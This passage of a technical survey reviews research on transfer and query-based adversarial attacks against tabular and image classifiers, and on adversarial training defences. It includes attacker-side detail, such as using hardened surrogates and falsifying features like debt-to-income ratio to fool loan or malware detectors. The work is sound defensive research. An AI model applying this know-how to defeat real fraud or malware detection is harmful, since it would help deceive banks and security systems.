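The PGD result is close to the reverse of the bank's problem. PGD doesn't work on random forests, so the researchers ran it on a neural network trained on the same data. In effect, they trained the forest on examples from a surrogate model, then tested it with a query-based attack. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.58 percentage points. Protection can fail to carry over in this direction too if the attacks differ enough.

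### Botnet detectors

Dyrmishi and colleagues got the opposite result on botnet traffic. They tested neural networks with FENCE, a gradient-based attack that changes the most influential feature and then updates the related features to satisfy the constraints. They trained one version of each network on FENCE examples and another on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the constraints.

Both versions reached 100% robust accuracy under FENCE on all three datasets. The gain was largest on Neris botnet traffic, where FENCE had fooled the undefended network every time. The Rbot botnet result means less, because FENCE had fooled that network only about 15% of the time. The network was also a poor detector, scoring 63.5 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

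PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, mostly by small amounts, while FENCE changed few. Both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A network that learned to rely less on that feature would resist both attacks, so training on PGD's invalid examples can protect against FENCE's valid ones, even though the PGD rows could never occur in real traffic. The experiment used neither queries nor a surrogate, so it doesn't show whether training on query-based examples protects against transfer attacks.

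### Comparing the direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues used two measures to explain why training helped in some cases and not in others. The first is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two attacks move the same row. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the two changes, it is

$$\cos(\delta_a,\delta_b)=\frac{\delta_a\cdot\delta_b}{\|\delta_a\|\,\|\delta_b\|}$$

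Suppose one attack raises an applicant's income by 0.3 and lowers the debt by 0.1, while another raises income by 0.1 and lowers debt by 0.3. The cosine similarity of the two changes is $0.06/0.10 = 0.6$. Changes in the same direction have a similarity of 1, whatever their sizes, and perpendicular changes have a similarity of 0.

The second measure, aggressiveness, describes how far an attack moves a row:

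$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{\|x'-x\|}{\|x^{nn}-x\|}$$

Here $x$ is the original row, $x'$ is the altered row, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest genuine row that the model correctly puts in the class the attacker wants. If an attack moves a rejected application by 0.2 and the nearest correctly approved application is 0.5 away, its aggressiveness is 0.4. Dividing by the distance to $x^{nn}$ allows comparison between datasets with different scales. For text, the researchers calculated both measures from the numbers that the language model computes for each sentence.

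| Data | Training attack and test attack | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness in training | Aggressiveness in the test | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Rbot botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
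| Virut botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Malware | MoEvA2, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The malware result stands out because AIMED moved files in a different direction from the training examples and far beyond their range, so the test examples were clearly outside the budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that examples that take little compute to generate are useful for training only if they resemble realistic ones in the direction and size of the changes and in which features are changed.

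The attacks' similarity in direction and size does not explain why the text classifiers were only partly protected while the network trained on the Neris botnet data resisted FENCE completely. The two text attacks were about as similar in direction as the botnet attacks, and closer in size. On Neris, FENCE was four times as aggressive as PGD. The shared feature on port 443 probably matters more there than similarity in direction or size.

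The malware figures also have a problem, because PGD, MoEvA2 and MoEvA2 without constraints all have the same mean similarity to AIMED (0.39) and the same standard deviation (0.17). This would be a strange coincidence, since PGD changed nearly every feature and MoEvA2 changed only the byte frequencies. The match would make sense if the researchers had compared the altered rows instead of the changes, because rows with tiny changes are all nearly identical to the originals. In that case, the high similarities for text and botnets could partly reflect the shared starting points.

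The published standard deviation of aggressiveness is 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2. These two figures are probably swapped, because MoEvA2's average is 0.02 over a few thousand files and no value is negative, which makes such a large spread impossible. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average of 42.26, and a typical file may have moved much less. A defender who uses this measure should look at the median as well as the mean.

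### Gradient-based training against transfer attacks

Of these studies, only *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* attacked hardened tabular models through surrogates. It used the method of Mądry and colleagues to train three kinds of neural network on gradient-based examples that ignored the feature constraints. The three were RLN, which learns how strongly to regularize each parameter, TabTransformer, which processes categories with a technique from language models, and VIME, which first learns to fill in missing values.

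Each transfer attack built its examples on an undefended network of a different kind from the hardened target. It used gradients first, then ran MoEvA2's search only on the rows where gradients had failed. For the results in the table, the attacker had the target's full training set. The direct attack used the same methods on the hardened network.

| Data and network | Undefended, transfer attack | Hardened, unaltered rows | Hardened, transfer attack | Hardened, direct attack |
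|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 39.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 56.2% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 35.7% | 93.9% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| Phishing, VIME | 84.0% | 93.4% | 88.7% | 69.7% |
| Loans, RLN | 18.5% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 66.1% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 23.1% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| Loans, VIME | 28.2% | 65.4% | 38.1% | 14.7% |

Adversarial training blocked most transfer attacks in five of the six cases. The transfer attack fooled the phishing RLN on about 58% of correctly classified addresses before adversarial training and 6% afterwards. Attackers who had only 10% of the training set, or separate data from the same source, got similar results against these five networks.

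The VIME network was the exception on the loan data, where a transfer attack reduced its accuracy from 65.4% to 38.1%. The direct attack reduced it to 14.7%, so the training had failed against both kinds of attack.

The hardened phishing networks did nearly the opposite, resisting transfer attacks well but losing much of their accuracy to a direct attack. This may be partly because all the surrogates were undefended, and a hardened target may share fewer mistakes with them than an undefended target does. An attacker who suspects that a bank has hardened its model could harden the surrogate too, but these tests did not cover that case.

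The examples had to satisfy the written constraints, but the researchers did not measure their coherence. On botnet traffic, no transfer attack succeeded even against an undefended network, so those tests can't show whether adversarial training helped.

### Why queries still fooled the phishing detectors

On phishing addresses, the training protected better against gradients than against queries. Before training, CPGD (another spelling of C-PGD) and MoEvA2 were about equally effective against RLN, with robust accuracies of 21.7% and 23.6%. After training, the figures were 81.1% and 56.3%. The gap depended on how far the attacks could move each row:

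| Budget (straight-line distance) | Hardened RLN under CPGD | Hardened RLN under MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.1% | 56.3% |
| 1.0 | 29.0% | 34.9% |

At a distance of 1.0, the gradient-based attack was slightly more effective again. The network had probably trained on much smaller changes. Its training budget was 4/255, or about 0.016. In image research, such a budget usually limits the change to each feature. If it did so here, the largest straight-line distance over the 63 phishing features was $\sqrt{63}\times 0.016 \approx 0.12$, and all three rows of the table would involve larger changes than the network had trained to withstand.

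The hardened RLN's robust accuracy on the address data also depended on the number of queries. With 2,500 queries per address, MoEvA2 left it at 83.4%, close to the figure for CPGD. This fell to 56.3% with 10,000 queries and 40.3% with 40,000. On the loan data, the hardened RLN stayed at about 66% to 67% over the same increase in queries.

Gradient-based adversarial training worked best on botnet traffic. With 40,000 queries, MoEvA2 reduced the undefended RLN to 1.0% robust accuracy, but the hardened version kept 96.8%. CPGD did not fool even the undefended network, so a defender who tested only with CPGD would have missed both that network's weakness and the improvement from training.

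The comparison between gradients and queries may also depend on how the researchers implemented CPGD. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a follow-up with almost the same title, reports that CPGD left an undefended RLN with 92.8% robust accuracy on the phishing data, compared with 21.7% in the earlier study at the same distance budget. The follow-up's improved attack, CAPGD, reduced robust accuracy to 12.6%. Such a large difference between the two CPGD results makes the exact size of the gap between gradients and queries uncertain. The attack that combined gradients and queries was more consistent, leaving the hardened RLN at 56.2% in both studies.

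### Gains that may come from favouring one class

Simonetto and colleagues added two more kinds of network and a set of intensive-care records. Adversarial training again worked unevenly. On the intensive-care data, it raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 45.9% to 65.1% but VIME's only from 50.3% to 52.1%. On the loan data, it lowered the robust accuracy of another network, STG, from 53.6% to 12.1%, because STG now misclassified most applications even before an attack.

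TabNet gained the most on the intensive-care data, rising from 5.3% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered records also rose, from 79.7% to 98.4%, and adversarial training rarely improves ordinary accuracy this much. These figures cover only the class under attack, so both gains may have come from TabNet putting nearly every patient in that class, the reverse of its collapse on the loan data. A defender would need to check accuracy on the other class before treating such a gain as protection against any attack, including a transfer attack.

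*TabularBench* (2024) tests whether synthetic rows can improve adversarial training. The researchers trained generators on the real data, produced 100 times as many rows, and filled half of each training batch with them. On phishing addresses, the best TabNet trained this way kept more than 40% robust accuracy when the attack's distance limit rose to 5, ten times the usual value, while the best one trained without synthetic rows fell to 0%. No generator was best in every comparison, but the simplest method, which mixes half the features of one real row with half of another from the same class, came first in 7 of 20.

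The benchmark also includes the malware data that Dyrmishi and colleagues used. Without adversarial training, all five kinds of network kept at least 93% robust accuracy under the combined attack. On the same data, AIMED fooled an undefended random forest almost a quarter of the time. The models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but AIMED also makes changes that the combined attack does not.

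### Training on the changes an attacker can really make

In the malware experiments, the forest resisted AIMED only after training on AIMED's own edits to real files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence around this idea. It hardens a type of detector used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a text report of what a program did in an isolated machine, such as which files it opened.

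Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward:

1. List the changes that malware authors can make without breaking their programs.
2. Let the learning program apply these changes to a report, one after another, until the detector classifies it as harmless.
3. Retrain the detector on the reports that fooled it.
4. Attack the new detector and repeat.

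The attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% within several rounds. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defender should train on every change an attacker can make, and possibly on no others. Training on impossible changes can make a model less robust to the possible ones. Their approach also allows theoretical guarantees for a clearly defined set of changes.

Such a guarantee would cover transfer attacks too, because a surrogate helps an attacker choose among the possible changes but doesn't add new ones. A success rate of 0% is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the trained attacker stopped finding combinations that worked. A bank could make a similar list of the entries an applicant can falsify, but it would still need to test examples from a surrogate to see whether its own search had missed any successful attacks.

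## What tests on image classifiers show

Researchers have tested transfer attacks on many more hardened models for images than for tables, partly because dozens of hardened image networks are free to download. These networks often appear almost immune to adversarial examples built on unhardened networks, but less so to examples built on another hardened network. Most of them were trained on gradient-based examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about models trained on query-based ones.

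### Why an example made on one model fools another

Models trained for the same task tend to rely on some of the same features, including ones that people don't notice. For example, if a faint texture is common in photographs of ostriches and rare elsewhere, many networks will learn to use it to recognize ostriches. If an attacker alters the texture to fool one of these networks, the altered photograph may fool the others too.

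This overlap can be measured by comparing the two models' gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls the measure gradient alignment. For changes measured by straight-line distance, it is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$R=\frac{\nabla_x L_s(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L_t(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla_x L_t(x,y)\|}$$

Here $L_s$ is the surrogate's loss and $L_t$ the target's loss on the same input $x$ with correct label $y$. If an attacker takes a short step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|\,R$. With full access to the target, the attacker could raise it by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|$. $R$ is therefore the fraction of this full-access increase that the transfer attack achieves.

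Suppose an image has only two pixels and the target's gradient is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. With full access, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. The attacker has two possible surrogates:

- Surrogate A has the gradient $(3, 4)$, so $R = 24/25 = 0.96$. The step is $(0.06, 0.08)$, and the target's loss rises by $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$.
- Surrogate B has the gradient $(4, -3)$, so $R = 7/25 = 0.28$. The step is $(0.08, -0.06)$, and the target's loss rises by $0.32 - 0.18 = 0.14$.

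Many image attacks limit the largest change to any pixel instead, and then only the signs of the gradient matter. If the attacker changes both pixels by 0.1 in the directions given by A's gradient, the target's loss rises by 0.7, as much as with full access. With B's gradient, it rises by only 0.1.

A gradient describes the loss only near an input, but most attacks take many steps. On a bumpy loss surface, these steps may lead to a peak that exists on the surrogate but not on the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes a way to adjust a surrogate to agree more closely with another model. This flattened the surrogate's loss surface, and adversarial examples made on the surrogate transferred better. However, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that studies disagree about whether flatness itself helps.

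The overall similarity of two networks seems to be a poor predictor of whether attacks transfer between them. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how similarly the layers of 20 image networks respond to the same pictures. They found no consistent correlation between this similarity and the success of transferred attacks. A decision tree predicted the success rate accurately for some attacks, including Square Attack and the boundary attack. But those two attacks succeeded on 94% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so guessing the average would also have been accurate.

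The success rates are also hard to interpret. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were built on, but most kinds succeeded more often after transfer to another network. One would expect them to succeed less often, especially the boundary attack, which stops just across the first network's decision boundary.

### Success rates against hardened networks

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a hardened one, using 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 4/255, which is four steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They then attacked nine hardened networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models. One of these was Swin-L, a large network trained on much more varied data.

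Nine of the attacks were transfer attacks built on a single ordinary surrogate. One of them, GHOST, randomly varies the surrogate at each step so that the adversarial example doesn't depend too much on one network. Another, LGV, trains the surrogate further and collects several versions of it along the way. Square Attack and SignFlip use only queries. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries. BASES attacks ten surrogates together and uses the target's outputs to decide how much weight to give each.

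| Attack | Type | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Transfer | 64.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| LGV | Transfer | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | Query-based, labels only | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Query-based, scores | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
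| AutoAttack | Full access | not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Adversarial training stopped nearly all the transfer attacks but was less effective against Square Attack. The hardened phishing detectors also resisted transfer attacks much better than MoEvA2's queries. The exact drop in Square Attack's success rate is uncertain because the paper gives the rate on the ordinary network as 79% twice, apparently for the 4/255 budget in one place and for 16/255 with twice as many queries in the other.

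The low figures for query-based attacks partly reflect a limit of 1,000 queries per image. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) allowed up to 100,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.03, nearly twice the earlier one. Under these limits, the SignFlip attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence it was tried on, even though it had to produce a particular wrong label. One of the two hardened networks had been trained only against changes of up to 1/255, but the other had been trained against larger ones.

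A network that does well against an attacker with full access may do worse against transfer attacks. One defence in the RobustBlack tests combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fooled it on 25.5% of images, the lowest rate among the nine defences. But BASES, a transfer attack, fooled it on 4.8% of images, compared with 1.3% for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues think the ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates, the networks used to craft the attack.

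### Attacks built on hardened surrogates

All the surrogates in those tests were ordinary networks. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer and hybrid attacks with hardened surrogates. For GHOST, they compared an ordinary network with a hardened one of the same design.

| Target | GHOST, ordinary surrogate | GHOST, hardened surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, hardened surrogates | Square Attack, no surrogate |
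|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% | over 40% |
| Hardened ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 14.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 20.6% |
| Hardened ConvNeXt-L | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Hardened Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

On Swin-L, the query-based Square Attack was about 16 times as successful as the transfer attack GHOST with an ordinary surrogate, but only slightly more successful than GHOST with a hardened one. A defender who tested only with ordinary surrogates would conclude that Swin-L resists transfer attacks far better than query-based attacks, even though most of that difference comes from the choice of surrogate.

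The BASES results may somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the hardened surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, and the same researchers hardened both. GHOST's surrogate had a different design and came from a different research group, so its result is better evidence that hardened networks share weaknesses in general.

Hardening the surrogate hardly helped LGV, whose success rate on Swin-L rose only from 1.1% to 1.6%, apparently because LGV's extra training undid the hardening. Ten of the networks that LGV derived from the hardened surrogate had a robust accuracy of 0% when attacked, compared with an average of 51.5% for GHOST's variants. LGV still succeeded 81.3% of the time against the ordinary ResNet-50, much as it would with an ordinary surrogate.

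Gradient alignment is a possible explanation. On 1,000 photographs, hardened targets had gradients closer to those of hardened surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the networks differed in design and size.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 networks. Against hardened targets, even the least effective hardened surrogates cut accuracy by more than ordinary surrogates did. The average difference was 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.7 points on ImageNet. Against ordinary targets, ordinary surrogates cut accuracy by more than hardened ones did, by 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 points on ImageNet.

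One paper calculates that tests using only ordinary surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. In the worst case, if the measured loss were 4 points, the actual loss would be about 15. The paper also argues that a defender can gain from keeping secret whether a model is hardened, because the attacker then doesn't know which kind of surrogate to use.

### Transfer between models trained in the same way

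Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary and hardened versions of three network designs, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. They built adversarial examples on each of the six networks and tested them on all six. Transfer between ordinary and hardened networks was generally very weak, except that examples from all the other networks fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 fairly often. With one of the attacks, the best surrogate for the hardened ResNet-50 was the hardened ConvNeXt-B, not the ordinary ResNet-50.

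Their explanation is based on spatial frequencies. Any image can be broken down into striped patterns of different widths. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, make up broad shapes and gradual shading, while narrow stripes make up edges and fine texture. The researchers applied a Fourier transform to each network's gradient to find which frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

The ordinary networks were about equally sensitive to most frequencies but insensitive to some, such as the very lowest. The hardened networks were most sensitive to the frequencies that had no effect on the ordinary ones. An attack mainly changes the frequencies its surrogate is sensitive to, so an example built on an ordinary network leaves unchanged much of what a hardened network relies on.

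This can only be part of the explanation, because the frequency maps show how strongly a network responds to each stripe width but not where the stripes lie. Two patterns can have stripes of the same width but be offset by half a cycle, so that one brightens every pixel the other darkens. Networks with similar maps can therefore have badly aligned gradients. The maps are also calculated from the gradients, so they are not independent evidence.

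Network design was a less reliable guide to transfer. In a separate comparison of 12 ordinary networks, examples transferred well between the ConvNeXt and Swin families, although the two process images quite differently. A measure that Zheng and colleagues call adversarial divergence was a better guide. It compares the changes that fool one network with those that fool another, and examples transferred better when these changes were more similar.

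### Hardened networks as sources of attacks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether hardening one network makes it more useful for attacking others. They hardened 36 networks by the same general method. From these they selected four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and used an ordinary and a hardened version of each. They ran the attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with MIG, a gradient-based attack designed to transfer between different kinds of networks.

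The table gives the targets' average accuracy. Before the attack, this accuracy was about 78% for the ordinary targets and 64% for the hardened ones.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The hardened targets kept about three quarters of their accuracy against attacks made with ordinary surrogates, but only a fifth against attacks made with hardened surrogates, where they did worse than the ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues conclude that widespread adversarial training could make individual networks safer while giving attackers better surrogates.

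To explain the result, they mapped which parts of an ostrich photograph mattered most to each network. The ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background. The hardened one relied on the head, body and legs, which other hardened networks probably use too. A few such maps illustrate this explanation but aren't enough to establish it.

Architecture also affected how well attacks transferred. Attacks made on the hardened ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, reduced a larger hardened transformer to 6.9% accuracy but left the hardened EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, at 27.8%. An ordinary surrogate can work better than a hardened one when it is closely related to the target. Attacks made on the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those made on the hardened DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

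In these tests, hardened surrogates also worked better against ordinary targets, but Djilani et al. and Fenaux et al. found the opposite. The results may differ because of how strongly the surrogates were hardened. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained their networks to withstand changes of only 2/255, while the RobustBlack surrogate was among the most robust available. A lightly hardened network may still share many weaknesses with ordinary ones.

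The attack budget was also large, at 16/255, eight times what the networks had trained to withstand. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can cause errors just by degrading the image. This could especially affect results for hardened surrogates, because attacking an object's shape may make it harder for anyone to recognise. The size of the hardened surrogates' advantage is therefore uncertain, but they showed the same advantage against hardened targets in the RobustBlack tests, which used a budget of 4/255.

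Other defences can also share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. With a budget of 4/255, a simple attack built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. However, the surrogate and the targets used the same classifier behind the purifier, and a real attacker would seldom have the target's classifier.

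### What carries over to tabular data

The effect of hardened surrogates is the most useful image result for a bank. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* tested its hardened phishing detectors only against attacks built on undefended surrogates, and attacks built on a hardened surrogate would probably have fooled them more often.

It's less clear what the image results mean for a bank that trains on query-based examples. Two networks trained on gradient-based examples seem to end up with similar weaknesses. Two models trained on examples from the boundary attack might too, but because that attack starts from random rows, it could leave each model with different weaknesses. An attacker who knows the bank's method could also train a surrogate using the same query-based attack. The bank wouldn't notice, because all the queries would go to the attacker's own model.

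The closest result for image classifiers comes from *GenAttack* (2018), which describes a query-based attack that needs no gradients. Earlier researchers had found that training networks on examples transferred from other models protected them strongly against transfer attacks. The GenAttack experiments found that this training gave weaker protection against queries, so protection against one kind of attack need not extend to the other. They don't show how well a model trained on query-based attacks resists attacks made through a surrogate.

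Some of the explanations don't apply to tables. Spatial frequencies depend on pixel order, but a bank can rearrange the columns of a loan table without changing its meaning. The idea of shared features does apply. Two loan models may both rely heavily on the debt-to-income ratio, and an application that misstates it could fool both. If adversarial training makes both models rely more on employment history, falsifying the employment history becomes the more effective attack.

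Gradient alignment can be calculated for tabular neural networks, but not usefully for tree ensembles. Wang and colleagues point out a similar problem with image defences that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. A bank could instead follow the idea behind adversarial divergence and compare the changes that fool each model:

1. Run HopSkipJump on the target and on the surrogate, starting from the same applications.
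2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two changes to each application.
3. Run the attack on the target again with a different random start, and compare the two results for the target in the same way.

The last step, a repeat run on the target, shows how much the changes differ by chance. If the changes from two runs on the target have an average similarity of 0.5, a similarity of 0.45 between the target and the surrogate suggests that the two models have much the same weaknesses. Without the repeat run, a similarity of 0.45 could be mistaken for a large difference between the models.

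Image attackers can download hardened surrogates trained on the same public photographs as the target, but someone attacking a bank would normally have to collect loan records and harden a surrogate themselves. They may not need many records, since a tenth of the training set gave attackers similar results against most hardened networks in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*.

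## Adding transfer attacks to the training

If a bank doubts that training on query-based examples will protect its model against transfer attacks, it can train on both kinds of example. Once the bank has a surrogate model, it can build each transfer example in a fraction of a second. It still has to decide how much weight to give each kind and which surrogates to use.

### The combined objective

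For each training row $x$ with correct label $y$, the bank makes a query-based example $x_q$ and a transfer example $x_t$. It then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\,w_c L(\theta,x,y) + w_q L(\theta,x_q,y) + w_t L(\theta,x_t,y)\,\bigr]$$

The weights $w_c$, $w_q$ and $w_t$ set how much the clean, query-based and transfer rows count. In the worst-case variant, only the more harmful of the two altered rows counts:

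$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \max\{L(\theta,x_q,y),\, L(\theta,x_t,y)\}\,\bigr]$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced the two approaches as the "avg" and "max" strategies. They differ in which rows the model learns from:

| Application | Loss, query-based | Loss, transfer | Average | Worst case |
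|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With averaging, the model trains on all four altered rows. In the worst-case variant, it trains only on the transfer version of A and the query-based version of B.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) explains that averaging prepares a model for an attacker who picks an attack at random, while the worst-case variant prepares it for one who picks the best attack. Suppose one model withstands 95% of query-based attacks and 55% of transfer attacks, and another withstands 75% of each. Both average 75%, but an attacker who can use either attack will fool the first model on 45% to 50% of applications. The same attacker could fool the second on as few as 25%, if both attacks succeed on the same applications.

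*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the worst-case variant turns into training on a single attack when that attack is much stronger than the others. For the bank, whether this happens depends largely on where each attack stops. HopSkipJump stops just across the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of nearly 50% and the usual loss is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A transfer example that lowers this probability to 20% has a loss of 1.61, so the model would train on that one. If the transfer example only lowers it to 70%, its loss is 0.36 and the model would train on the query-based example. The model would therefore train on query-based examples mainly where the transfer attack had failed.

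In image experiments, the worst-case and averaging variants have performed similarly. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on small colour photographs with two attacks, one that limits the largest change to any pixel and one that limits the sum of all changes. Against an attacker who picks the better attack for each image, the worst-case network kept 61.1% accuracy and the averaging network 59.4%. Networks trained on only one of the attacks kept at most 53.1%. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a slight advantage for a worst-case strategy, but not in every case, especially when one attack is much stronger than the other.

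It seems to matter more that the model sees both attacks throughout training. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) further trained an already hardened image network on one type of attack at a time. Summed across all attack types, robust accuracy fell. Long training on one attack can move the parameters so far that the network loses its robustness to the others. They propose switching attacks often, favoring those that have recently brought the most improvement and those that training has neglected. With only two kinds of attack, training could simply alternate between them.

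### Whether one model can withstand both

Even with training on both attacks, there may be no model that can withstand both. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this can happen, using an artificial dataset that resembles the bank's situation. The dataset has one strong feature, which usually indicates the correct class by itself, and many weak features that are informative only in combination. In their proof, one attack changes every feature slightly, much as the boundary attack does. The other makes one large change, which is closer to a transfer attack that alters a few features.

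The first attack can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, while the second can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the weak ones overall. Suppose the bank receives an application whose strong feature looks good and whose weak features look bad. It could be a good application altered by the first attack or an identical-looking bad one altered by the second. Any model must classify both the same way and so get one of them wrong. Its average error across the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing.

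The proof assumes that attackers alter applications from both classes. If the only applicants who cheat are those who deserve rejection, the bank can avoid the conflict by approving an application only when the strong and weak features agree. But it then rejects some honest applicants whose features disagree by chance.

The conflict between the attacks is also less extreme on real data. On the colour photographs, networks trained on a single attack kept 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against that attack. Without any conflict, one network trained on both could therefore have reached at most 66.2%, and the worst-case network came within about five points of that. Combining two specialised models doesn't reliably solve the problem, because an ensemble of two models that each withstand one attack may withstand neither.

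An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one input. Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case network for pixel changes and small rotations was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine them. If a bank trains its model on query-based and transfer examples separately, the model could have a similar gap against hybrid attacks, which build an example on a surrogate model and then refine it with queries.

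### How a model can look robust without being robust

Researchers first added transfer examples to training because of a failure. An earlier team had hardened Inception v3, an image network, with a single-step attack, which calculates one gradient and takes one step. The network withstood that attack well. Multi-step attacks still fooled it, but they seldom transferred between models, so the team concluded that it was also safe from attackers without access to it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that it was not, because training had led the network to what they call a degenerate solution:

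1. The single-step attack calculates the gradient at the original input and takes one step of the full allowed size in that direction. This works only if the slope at the input indicates where the loss is high further away.
2. Suppose the loss is high if a feature rises by 0.1 and low if it falls by 0.1. The gradient points upwards, so the attack raises the feature and finds the high loss.
3. Training can fix this by lowering the loss at $+0.1$, which is what the defender wants.
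4. Training can also leave the high loss in place and add a tiny ripple around the original value that slopes the other way. The gradient now points downwards, so the attack lowers the feature and finds only the low loss.
5. The training loss is small in both cases, so the defender can't tell them apart by looking at it.
6. The ripple misleads only attackers who use this network's gradient. One who calculates the direction on another model raises the feature and still finds the high loss.

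Several measurements support this account. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the hardened network. The hardened network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss surface near the inputs had not become flat. When the attacker moved off the ripple by taking a small random step before calculating the gradient, the hardened network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

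The solution was to add examples built on other networks that were already trained. The network in training can't weaken these examples, because its parameters aren't used to make them. Tramèr and colleagues alternated between examples from the current network and examples from the already trained ones. They then tested the trained network with 20 transfer attacks built on three networks they had not used in training. The table gives error rates for Inception v3.

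| Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack, full access | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step examples from itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Plus examples from two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Plus examples from three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

In the second row, the transfer attack does more damage than a single-step attack with full access to the network, which may be a sign of a degenerate solution. Adding the third fixed network hardly reduced the transfer error. It also left the network being trained much weaker against the direct attack, because fewer of the training examples came from that network itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from using examples the network being trained can't influence, and only a little from their variety.

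The best network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. By 2020, stronger transfer attacks had reduced its accuracy to 22%, and Tramèr and colleagues added a note that training on multi-step attacks had superseded their method.

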